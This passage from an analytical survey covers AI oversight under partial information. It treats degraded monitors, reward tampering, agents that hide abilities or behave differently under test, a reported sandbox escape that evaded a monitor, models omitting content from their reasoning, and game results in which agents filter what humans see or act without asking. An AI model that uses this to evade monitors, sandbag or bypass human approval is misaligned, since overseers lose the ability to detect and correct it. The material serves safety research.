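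Both estimates were correct when the overseer made them, but each led to a policy that made it wrong. The POMDP's tables give the effect of inspecting a particular change, but not the effect of being known to inspect often. Random audits can break the cycle, but choosing how often to audit requires a game model.

### A monitor that is worse than the overseer believes

An agent that lowers the detection rate does the most damage when the overseer doesn't notice. Suppose the running example's monitor really detects 10% of harmful outputs, while the overseer still believes that it detects 90%. The false-alarm rate is still 5%, and the overseer goes on stopping every flagged output. The expected loss per task is

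- 0.01 × 0.90 × $100 = $0.90 from missed harm, and
- 0.99 × 0.05 × $10 = $0.495 from false alarms.

The total loss is $1.395, although the overseer expects to lose only $0.595. Having no monitor would be better, because approving everything loses $1.00. An overseer who knew the real detection rate would calculate that a flagged output has only a 2% chance of being harmful, well below the 9.1% at which stopping becomes worthwhile. This overseer would ignore the flags and lose $1.00.

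For a true detection rate d, stopping every flagged output loses

(1 − d) + 0.495 dollars per task.

This equals $1.00 when d is 49.5%. Below that break-even rate, an overseer who trusts the monitor does worse than one who has none.

Inspecting the flagged outputs instead of stopping them removes most of the extra loss. At $2 per inspection, the total loss is $0.90 + 0.0505 × $2, or about $1.00. The overseer no longer stops harmless work, but still misses 90% of the harm.

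The flags may not reveal the problem. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags ten of those along with 495 harmless ones. The overseer expected 585 flags but sees 505. The correction formula for noisy monitors then gives a harm rate of about 0.06%, so the agent appears to have become much safer.

Inspecting every flagged output would not show whether the agent had improved, either. The overseer would find ten harmful outputs, but 90 others could have got through. If the agent had instead improved and produced only 11 harmful outputs, a monitor with a 90% detection rate would also flag about ten of them. It would flag about 509 outputs in all, compared with 505 in the first case, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

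The overseer can tell the two cases apart by inspecting a random sample of unflagged outputs. A sample of 300 costs $600, and the chance of finding at least one harmful output in it is 94% if the monitor is failing and 3% if the agent has improved. The overseer should draw the sample after the agent has finished the work, so that the agent cannot treat the sampled outputs differently. The inspection must also be able to recognise harmful outputs that the monitor missed.

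Testers can expose a tired reviewer by planting changes they know to be harmful, but this test is less reliable when the agent influences what the overseer perceives. The monitor may still detect 90% of the harmful changes that testers write but only 10% of those that the agent writes.

### Corrupted reward channels

An agent can learn from feedback that its own actions have distorted. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds a corruption function C to a Markov decision process. In state s, the true reward is r, but the agent observes C(s, r).

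In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is. In another, an agent trained on a boat-racing game scores highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but loses every race. Unlike noise, these errors don't average out, and monitored MDPs exclude them.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less total true reward the agent earns than it could have earned if it had known the true rewards. They prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

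A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 for baking a cake. In one possible world both observations are correct, and in another both are corrupt and the true rewards are reversed. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it divides its time the same way in both. If it spends k of 100 steps in the shower and the rest baking, it earns k in the first world and 100 − k in the second. In at least one of them, it earns no more than 50 of a possible 100.

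Everitt and colleagues point out that this theorem is unsurprising because it assumes no connection between observed and true rewards. Their next, more informative result assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even if at most two states are corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, its average loss can approach 0.9 per step, on a scale where the best reward is 1.

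The same is true of an agent that tries to maximize the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. After exploring, this agent settles on the state that seems best given its prior beliefs. In one of the worlds that fit its observations, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward. The agent never finds out, because it only observes a state's reward while it is in that state.

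The remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which distorts the feedback the agent receives there. An ordinary learner observes a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. One of these observations could be false, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can observe both rewards from both states and gets 0 and 1 each time, only the first possibility remains, because either of the others would require both states to distort the feedback.

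Suppose that at most q states distort the feedback the agent receives in them. The agent can still learn each state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, because most of those observations must then be correct. Everitt and colleagues judge stories that convey human values and occasional careful evaluations by a person to be the safest forms of feedback. For the coding agent, a reviewer could examine a copy of the finished work on a machine that the agent can't reach.

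The guarantee assumes that distortion depends on where the agent receives the feedback, not on what the feedback is about. This is plausible for broken sensors. The assumption fails if reviewers share a blind spot, because they will misjudge the same flaw wherever they examine it, and a majority vote won't correct the error. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, so it doesn't cover settings where mistakes can be irreversible.

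The proof guarantees learning in finite time, but its upper bound on that time can be enormous. With 100 states, four actions and an average of at most ten steps between any two states, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. This is a worst-case bound for an agent that explores at random, and a better method could be far faster.

Everitt and colleagues also consider making the agent choose at random among states that look good, instead of always taking the best-looking one. If 100 states look good and two of them are corrupt, a random choice picks a corrupt one only 2% of the time. This helps only if the good states greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

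### What a test can show about an agent that notices more

Developers also test agents before deploying them, and an agent can influence the result by choosing how to answer. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks what such tests can establish when the agent can make finer distinctions than its evaluator.

The theory describes each party by a partition, which groups together all the inputs that the party can't tell apart. In Mahran's example, an input is a worked solution to a problem. The reasoning is valid or flawed and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible inputs. The evaluator reads only the final answer. It sends a solution to the agent and accepts any reply that looks the same to it as what it sent. Mahran calls this the echo test and compares several agents, including these:

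- One reads both the reasoning and the answer. It always replies with a valid solution that has the same final answer, and it passes on all 20 inputs.
- Another reads only the final answer. It gives exactly the same replies and also passes.
- A third reads only the final answer and mistakes an 8 for a 3. It has to give the same reply to both, so it fails on at least one of them.

Passing therefore shows that an agent can make at least the distinctions the evaluator can, because an agent that notices less can't invent the missing ones. It doesn't show whether the agent notices more, since such an agent can work out how the evaluator would classify an input and respond as if it noticed nothing else. If the evaluator treated failure as a sign that an agent was hiding an ability, it would accuse the honest agent that confuses 8 and 3 and miss an agent that passed while concealing its ability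 to read the reasoning.

Mahran also proves that if an agent exactly imitates a weaker one, no evaluator who sees only their behaviour can tell them apart. So a safety argument that an agent lacks some ability needs either evidence beyond the agent's behaviour or the assumption that the agent cooperated.

How far this applies to real agents depends on several assumptions:

- The theorem shows that a suitable way of answering exists, not that the agent can find it. The agent must also know how the evaluator perceives its answers. Mahran cites experiments by Li and colleagues (2025) in which models deliberately underperformed while a monitor read their reasoning. Among attempts that succeeded in lowering the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did. Most informed attempts still failed to get past the monitor.
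- To pass as the evaluator's equal on every test, the agent must notice everything that the evaluator notices. Mahran expects that in most pairs, each party will notice some things that the other misses. An agent can still hide a particular ability if it notices enough in the part that the evaluator checks.
- Each input always gets the same reply. If replies are random, an agent that can't tell two inputs apart has at most a one in four chance of passing on both. Repeating each test five times reduces this to less than one in a thousand.
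- The evaluator tries every relevant input, which is infeasible for a real agent.
- The agent itself doesn't change. Developers who can alter a model have more options. Mahran discusses work by Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark.

The theory also implies limits on what an agent can hide when the overseer has several sources of information. Suppose a system log records which files the agent changed but not what the changes did, and the agent can't alter the log. In its summary, the agent can describe a harmful edit as a harmless edit to the same file, because the log would be the same in either case, but it can't claim to have left the file alone without contradicting the log.

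Mahran proves more generally that an agent can use a source it controls to pass off one situation as another only if every other source looks the same in both. This result holds if the overseer checks the sources against each other and the agent does not disturb the sources outside its control. An independent log can therefore be more useful than a closer reading of the agent's summary. Asking the agent to explain itself in the same text does not add an independent source.

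### Different agents that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies similar reasoning to an agent's goals. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- Some possible agents can respond to clues about whether they are in a test.
- Two different agents behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

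Therefore, no test in those situations can tell the two agents apart. The probability of any test record depends only on the evaluator's inputs, the clues available to the agent and the agent's replies. These have the same probabilities for both agents, so each possible record does too.

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and it doesn't need either agent to recognise the test. In Santos-Grueiro's illustration, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but only half the time in real use. One agent avoids the lava in any case. Another relies on the guardrails and fails without them. A third aims to take as few steps as possible and uses a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. All three cross safely in the tests, so their results are the same even though the second agent lacks a skill and the third has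 a different goal.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to comply when there were explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently without them. This shows that such models are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

Even given the theorem, passing a test can still be evidence that an agent is good. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is bad. All good agents pass a test, and 80% of bad ones fail it. If the agent passes, the probability that it is bad falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2%. If the remaining bad agents always pass, repeating the test can't lower this probability further, so the overseer needs a different test or another source of evidence.

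Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and real use. Let I be the mutual information between the agent's observations and the setting it is in, which measures how much those observations reveal about whether it is in a test. Tests and real use are equally likely in this calculation. The probability of any kind of action can then differ between the two settings by at most

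√(2 × I), with I measured in natural units.

If the agent's observations reveal nothing about the setting, I is zero and the agent must behave the same in tests and real tasks. If its best guess from those observations is right 60% of the time, with both kinds of error equally likely, I is about 0.02 and the limit is 20 percentage points. An agent that never does harm in tests could then still do harm in up to 20% of real tasks. Lowering that figure to 1% would require that the best guess be right no more than 50.5% of the time. Tests would therefore have to be almost perfectly realistic to rule out even the running example's rate of harm.

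Assuming more about the agent sometimes makes it possible to predict more. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system does what it expects to work best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Among the 40% of its patients who have good blood pressure, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI then moves to patients who all take a drug that gives them good blood pressure.

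An observer can't rule out either treatment, even though treatment 1 looks better, because the AI may expect people whose blood pressure is good only because of the drug to respond differently. The success rate it expects from treatment 1 could be anywhere from 40 percentage points below to 80 points above the rate it expects from treatment 0. By the paper's formula, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the original patients had had good blood pressure and the success rates had been unchanged. Tests are therefore more informative when they cover most of the conditions the agent will meet in use. But the observer must know the agent's goal to do this calculation, and an overseer who suspects a hidden goal doesn't know it.

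### Evidence from 2026

Agents now often consider that they might be in a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that several developers have reported seeing this in their models' reasoning, including Anthropic for Opus 4.7 and OpenAI for GPT 5.5. It expects more capable models to be better at hiding their suspicion. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes testing in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

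That figure alone doesn't show that the tests are misleading, because an overseer also needs to know how often the model suspects a test in real use. If the rate were the same there, behaviour that depended on suspicion would not differ between the two settings. If the model suspected a test in only 50% of real sessions, the rate of that behaviour could differ by up to 46 percentage points. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on the same findings, adds that models sometimes performed differently when they were monitored.

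In another of the institute's tests, researchers asked models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a system can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped without an alarm in about 16% of all runs. The developer's safeguards were off. The monitor detected nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

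Monitors that read an agent's reasoning may also have less of it to read. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

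Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. In the running example, suppose the share of harmful outputs falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the monitor's detection rate falls from 90% to 40%. The share of outputs that are harmful and get past the monitor then triples, from 0.1% to 0.3%. An overseer who still stops every flagged output loses about $0.80 per task, up from $0.595. An overseer who knows about both changes would ignore the flags and lose $0.50, which is less than the loss before the changes.

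If a monitor stops working altogether, the overseer may eventually notice from the lack of flags. The running example's monitor normally flags 5.85% of outputs, so while it works there is only a 5% chance that 50 outputs in a row go unflagged. Most of its flags are false alarms, but they still show that the monitor is running. If 1% of outputs were harmful, a working monitor with the error rates Anthropic measured for its earlier classifier would have a 54% chance of such a run. The failure of a more accurate monitor is therefore harder to notice, so the overseer needs a separate check that it is working.

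Deliberately poor work can be even harder to recognise. Suppose a coding agent completes 20% of a set of very difficult tasks when it does its best, but only 15% when it secretly holds back.

A single failure is then almost no evidence that the agent is holding back, because it fails on 80% of the tasks when it does its best and 85% when it holds back. A failure is therefore only about 1.06 times as likely when it holds back. To detect the difference, an overseer has to compare the agent's failure rates on many similar tasks, some from work where it may be holding back and some from work where it has no reason to. If the tasks were independent, the overseer would need about 900 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

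## When agent and overseer share a goal but not their information

An agent that hides part of a log may be covering up a failure, or it may know something about the log that the overseer doesn't. Common-payoff games let researchers study the second case on its own. All players receive the same reward, so any loss comes from differences in what they know or from failures to coordinate, not from bad intent.

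### Assistance games with two partial views

In an assistance game, a human and an AI agent share a reward function that depends on the human's preferences θ, which only the human knows. A supervision POMDP also hides θ from the agent, but it treats the human's behaviour as given, whereas in an assistance game the human chooses a policy too. Emmons and colleagues study partially observable assistance games, in which neither player necessarily sees the state of the world. Each player has their own actions and signals, and the observation kernel is

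O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A),

the chance that the human receives signal o_H and the agent receives o_A when their actions a_H and a_A have led to state s′. Each player can therefore affect what the other perceives. An optimal pair consists of the two policies that together earn the highest expected reward.

Finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every game. Even checking a proposed solution to a problem in NEXP can take exponential time. If the players shared all their private information, the game would become an ordinary POMDP. Solving it would then be PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier.

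An optimal agent often has a reason to be open. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and the reward is 0. If the agent turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected reward is 0.5. The agent in Lang and colleagues' example learned to suppress errors because training rewarded it for how its work looked. In the CUDA example, the reward depends on the outcome of the human's decision, so the agent gains by revealing its failures.

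### Hiding something to pass on information

An action counts as observation interference if the agent could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but gave the human a more informative signal. As in the discussion of garbling, one signal is more informative than another if the human could produce the second by scrambling the first. An agent that writes a short summary to save time is not interfering, because writing a long one would have a different reward.

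Emmons and colleagues find that an agent that shares the human's goals may still interfere with the human's observations to pass on what it knows, to find out what the human wants, or to make an error-prone human's choice easier.

In their example of passing on information, the human asks for a list of which of ten versions of CUDA are available and then installs one. Only some of the available versions are compatible with the other software on the machine. The agent knows which, but it can't send a message. It can only remove entries from the list.

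Suppose five versions are available and two are compatible. With the full list, the human has a 40% chance of choosing one that works. If the agent removes the three incompatible versions, the chance is 100%. Removing an entry is interference, because leaving it in would have shown the human more about availability and changed nothing else. Yet every optimal pair in this game involves removing entries. The human doesn't need to know about the removals and can install any version on the list.

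The paper proves that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere if the human also plays optimally. The same is true of an agent that can send the human everything it has observed without penalty. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so the paper expects the problem to arise even with agents that can write to their users.

### Why interference need not make beliefs false

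A shortened list can mislead someone who assumes it is complete. Suppose each version is available with probability 50% and, independently, compatible with probability 50%. The filtered list then omits a version 75% of the time: 50% because it is unavailable and 25% because it is available but incompatible. A human who knows the agent's policy will conclude that a missing version has a one in three chance of being available, while one who doesn't know about the filter will put that chance at zero. Both will install a working version, but the second would be wrong to tell a colleague that the missing versions are unavailable.

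The first human's beliefs are calibrated, meaning they match the true frequencies. A human who knows the game and the agent's policy can always form such beliefs. In their proof, Emmons and colleagues treat the agent as part of the environment and its past observations as part of the hidden state, so the human can update beliefs as in any POMDP. The result still holds if the agent changes its policy between games by a rule the human knows, or if the human has only probabilities for the agent's possible policies, provided those probabilities are calibrated.

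The example is consistent with the theorem that free information never lowers the expected reward of a lone decision-maker who uses it correctly. The human does better with the filtered list, even though the full list contains more information about availability, because the agent's choice of what to remove also conveys information. If the human knows the agent's policy, each entry on the filtered list means "available and compatible", whereas the full list does not show which entries are compatible. Neither list is a garbling of the other, because each contains information the other lacks.

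The paper therefore adds a second definition that compares whole policies instead of single actions. A policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects and rewards but give the human more information, assuming the human knows which policy the agent follows. By this definition, filtering the list is not interference. The paper proves that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair without interference at the policy level.

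The main step in the proof is the same as for a lone decision-maker. If a more informative policy is available, the agent can switch to it, and the human can scramble the extra information and act as before, so the pair earns at least as much. Since there might be an endless series of more informative policies, the proof uses, among the optimal policies, the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state.

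The policy-level definition also has the odd consequence that an agent can count as interfering when it has hidden nothing. For example, if an agent knows that a door is locked, visibly trying the handle would show the human that it is locked, so not trying it can count as interference.

### Hiding something to learn what the human wants

The theorem guarantees only that some optimal pair avoids interference. In that pair, the human may have to behave in a way no real person would.

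Suppose a human has to choose between two computers with ordinary processors (CPUs), one from AMD and one from Intel. Choosing the right brand is worth 1 to the human. Later, the agent will choose between a CPU machine and one with graphics processors (GPUs) for the human, and the right choice is worth 10. The agent doesn't know either preference, and for each choice it initially thinks the two options are equally likely to be right.

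If the agent shows the options truthfully, the human picks the preferred brand and earns 1. That choice doesn't reveal whether the human wants a GPU, so the agent has to guess later and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the agent instead makes one of the machines look as if it has a GPU, the human's choice reveals that more important preference. The human then gets the preferred brand only half the time, which earns 0.5 on average, but the agent's later choice is always right and earns 10, for a total of 10.5.

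The players could also earn 10.5 without any false display if the human chose the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs". But they would have to agree on this code beforehand, and the human would have to ignore which machine was better. Emmons and colleagues show that if the human picks the better-looking option, the best agent interferes, even by the policy-level definition. The agent has no incentive to interfere if it and the human can communicate freely in both directions. It could ask the human, but the authors have in mind an agent that makes so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden.

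### Hiding something to make a choice easier

Even if neither player has private information, an agent may gain by showing less to a human who makes mistakes. In the paper's example, a human chooses between two flags for a command. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The agent can show the full manual, which gives both values, or a short summary, which shows only which flag is better. The human is noisily rational, with β = 1.

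| What the human reads | Difference the human sees | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 27% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, average of the two | | 13.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 (the average) | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The summary is slightly better than the manual because it keeps the human from knowing when little is at stake. The paper suggests that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but its formula has no term for length. The simulated human reads the manual perfectly, then chooses carelessly when the difference between the options is small. The example is therefore weak evidence about long logs, but it does show that extra information can hurt someone who responds to it imperfectly.

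The summary's advantage also depends on how error-prone the human is. In this example, the manual is better if β is below about 0.8, because a human who chooses almost at random benefits from seeing the large differences. At high β, the human almost never errs with either document, so the summary's advantage nearly disappears.

### An experiment on private information

To measure the trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product and the agent sees the second number for some of them. The agent can hide products before the human chooses among the rest. The human usually, but not always, prefers products with a high first number. Hiding the products with the lowest second numbers passes on some of what the agent knows, but it also removes options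 that the human may have good reason to choose.

In 30,000 simulated games per setting, an agent with no private information did best by hiding nothing, and agents that saw more numbers gained from hiding more products. When the human chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding all but one product, which amounts to making the choice for the human.

For a human who always picks the visible product with the highest first number, the average value can be calculated exactly:

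| Products hidden | Agent sees none of the second numbers | Agent sees all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

A fully informed agent should hide two or three products, but this is a crude substitute for telling the human all its numbers. With those numbers, the human could pick the product with the highest sum, worth 1.48 on average.

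### The off-switch game with a partial view

The same differences in information affect whether an agent lets a human stop it. In the original off-switch game, published by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, an agent considers an action with value u to the human. It can act, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or wait and let the human decide. The human knows u and permits the action only if u is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(u, 0). This is never less than the agent could get by deciding alone. For example, if u is equally likely to be 10 or −10, acting and switching off are both worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 5.

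*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) recasts this as a game in which the human conveys private information to the agent by a message. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds actions with which the agent can block a shutdown or cause one, and requires a safe agent to do neither. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) change the agent's side of the problem, so that the agent may know things that the human doesn't.

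Their main example is about deleting files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The agent has a piece of code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
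|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks. The human can't tell what kind of code it is, so they decide by the average value. On version 1.0 the average is −1 and the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2 and the human approves. The expected reward is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

If the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, legacy code contributes (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. For modern code, the human refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, which contributes 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The total is 1.75, which is higher than for any other pair of policies. The best agent therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

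This doesn't require the human to work out what a question means. In both cases the human refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0. When the agent can predict that the human's answers will do more harm than good, it gains by not asking.

### When an agent can always defer

Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the agent's observations add nothing to the human's, meaning they are at most a garbled version of what the human sees. This holds even if the human doesn't see the whole state. In the file example, a human who could also recognise the type of code would approve exactly the two good combinations, so always asking would earn (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. The result would be the same if the agent could tell the human the type of code. If the agent knows everything the human knows, it can act optimally without ever asking.

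One might expect that an agent would ask more often as the human learned more. The paper shows that this can fail, using another version of the file example. There are now three versions of the operating system and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely:

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, they refuse on 1.0 and 1.1, where the average value is −0.75, and approve on 2.0. The best agent always asks, and the expected reward is (3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 1.

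If the human sees the full version, they can refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1 and 2.0, which is right for type B. But for type A, these answers block the run worth +1 and allow the one worth −2. Asking about type A would contribute (−2 + 3) ÷ 6, while running it without asking contributes (1 − 2 + 3) ÷ 6, twice as much. The best agent now asks only about type B and earns 8/6, or 4/3. If it still asked about everything, the better-informed human would raise the reward only to 7/6.

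Other plausible remedies can also make the agent ask less. One is to give the agent less information. In an example about fixing bugs, an agent that can distinguish "some" bugs from "many" asks when there are few or some, but an agent that can't distinguish them asks only when there are few. Communication can have the same effect if the channel is too narrow. In one family of games, the agent has three possible observations. Without messages, it always asks and earns 7.5. With two possible messages, it asks only after two of the observations, which can be arbitrarily rare, and earns 9.75. With three messages, it can describe everything it sees, and always asking is optimal again, earning 10.25.

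In all these games, more information or more messages never lower the reward of an optimal pair. They can lower it if the human ignores that the agent has asked and decides as if the agent weren't there. In one example, such a human refuses an action that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −3, because the average is negative. A less-informed human, who can't distinguish this case from one worth +1, approves both. The agent can often tell when the action would be bad, and then it switches itself off. The less-informed human gets an average reward of 1/2, and the better-informed one gets 1/3.

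Garber and colleagues don't conclude that bypassing the human is fine whenever it raises the reward. A reward function may leave out some of what people care about, and a designer may prefer an agent that always asks. In the first file example, always asking would lower the expected reward by 0.75 per task. It is an open question whether such cases are common in practice.

### When a question has to carry the warning

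Tong's warehouse example has private information on both sides. The robot knew the grasp was hazardous but didn't ask, because the operator put the chance of a hazard at 30% and would have approved the grasp anyway.

The general solution depends on two probabilities. Let q be the operator's belief that the grasp is hazardous, and b the robot's belief that the operator is the kind of person who would want to stop a hazardous grasp. If both sides understand that the robot asks only about hazards, it should ask about a hazard whenever

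b > cost of asking ÷ (harm avoided − cost of oversight) = 100 ÷ 840 ≈ 12%.

The operator's prior belief q doesn't appear, because the question reveals the hazard. If the operator treats the question as uninformative, asking is worthwhile only if q is also above 34%, the point at which the operator would stop the grasp anyway. Tong uses the term "slab" of avoidable harm for the region where b is high enough but q is too low. A safer robot can make this worse, because q falls further below the threshold as hazards become rarer, giving the operator even less reason to stop the rare dangerous grasp.

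Questions also work as warnings only if the robot asks them selectively. If it asked about every grasp, the operator's belief would stay at 30%, the operator would approve, and each question would waste 100. Frequent permission prompts from coding agents may have this problem, since Claude Code users approve the vast majority of the prompts they see.

Over repeated rounds, an operator who ignores questions can still learn from outcomes. In the warehouse, one hazardous grasp is enough, because every outcome it can produce raises the operator's belief above 34%. But that grasp has an expected value of −840. Learning takes longer when outcomes are less obvious. Suppose the operator starts with a belief of 10% and sees only an alarm, which sounds after 22% of hazardous grasps and 5.85% of safe ones. By Tong's formula, the operator needs an average of about 11 to 20 hazardous grasps to reach the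 threshold.

The robot can shorten this by asking even when it expects the operator to approve. If the operator takes the question into account from the next round on, the robot loses 100 and makes one bad grasp, and the operator stops later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, always asking about hazards beats never asking if b exceeds 0.12 ÷ 0.9, or about 13%. Tong has not found the best policy for repeated rounds, which might combine both ways of learning. An important restriction of the game is that the operator can't intervene unless the robot asks.

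### Finding a good pair of policies

Optimal pairs can be hard to compute. The off-switch games above last one round, which makes them easier than assistance games in general, but Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair reaches a given reward is still NP-complete. If the human infers nothing from the agent's choice to ask, the best agent is easy to compute because the human's answers are fixed.

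*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a human and an agent can learn a good pair of policies through repeated play. In each round, the human has a preference and takes an action, and the agent sees only that action before responding. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The paper's algorithms nevertheless run in polynomial time, and over many rounds the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned.

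No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that seem intractable. This limit applies to the worst case, and many games may be easier. But the agent in this model has no private information and learns the true reward after each round. An overseer who misperceives the agent's work could not supply that feedback.

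*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of much easier games, in which a single action can reveal the human's goal. In the paper's example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. For shape 1, the only useful next move is to put a block at the side. For shape 2, putting a block at the side or on top is equally useful.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 25% chance that the human wants shape 1, and the human puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the human is simply building will calculate

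0.25 × 1 ÷ (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%,

so it will go on to build shape 2. A block on top would have been evidence for shape 2 as well. A human who wants shape 1 therefore has no move that prevents the mistake. The remedy is a robot that expects the human to choose moves for what they convey. Someone who wanted shape 2 could have made that clear with a block on top, so a block at the side must mean shape 1. The paper proves that, for this class of games, one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair.

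The paper mentions an objection from earlier work that the method may be sensitive to whether the human intends to teach the robot. It replies that the method makes the robot more responsive to the human either way. But responsiveness can hurt a human who isn't trying to convey anything. By the calculation above, if such a human puts a block at the side, there is a 60% chance that they want shape 2, but the robot would confidently build shape 1.

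### How much depends on the assumptions

These games assume that feedback is free or has a known cost, that both players know the game, and that they share a reward.

The original off-switch result depends on feedback being free. In the running example, a reliable inspection costs $2 but prevents only $1 of harm on average. An agent that shares the human's goal and can't tell which of its outputs are harmful should therefore act without asking. A designer who wants it to ask anyway has to require it.

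Common knowledge is harder to justify. If the warehouse operator believes that the robot asks about every hazard, the operator will conclude that the grasp is safe when the robot doesn't ask. But if the robot's sensors miss half of the failing brackets, the chance of a hazard when it doesn't ask is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18%. So the convention that makes the robot's questions useful can also mislead an operator who overestimates what the robot can detect.

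Because these results assume a shared reward, they show that even an ideal assistant may hide information or avoid asking. An overseer therefore can't treat either behavior as proof of bad intent. The overseer also can't assume that the agent means well, because an agent with another goal could remove the same entries from the same list. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. In the CUDA example, the agent could say that it had removed three incompatible versions and offer the full list, which would also let the human check whether they were incompatible.

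## When goals differ: audits, incentives and worst-case planning

An agent with goals of its own may behave well only when it expects the overseer to check. Game models can represent an overseer who anticipates this when choosing a policy.

### Games with partial views, and beliefs about beliefs

A partially observable stochastic game extends a POMDP to several players. They share one state and one set of transition probabilities, but each player has its own actions, signals and reward. Assistance games are the special case in which all players have the same reward. When rewards differ, the overseer's best policy depends on the agent's policy. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

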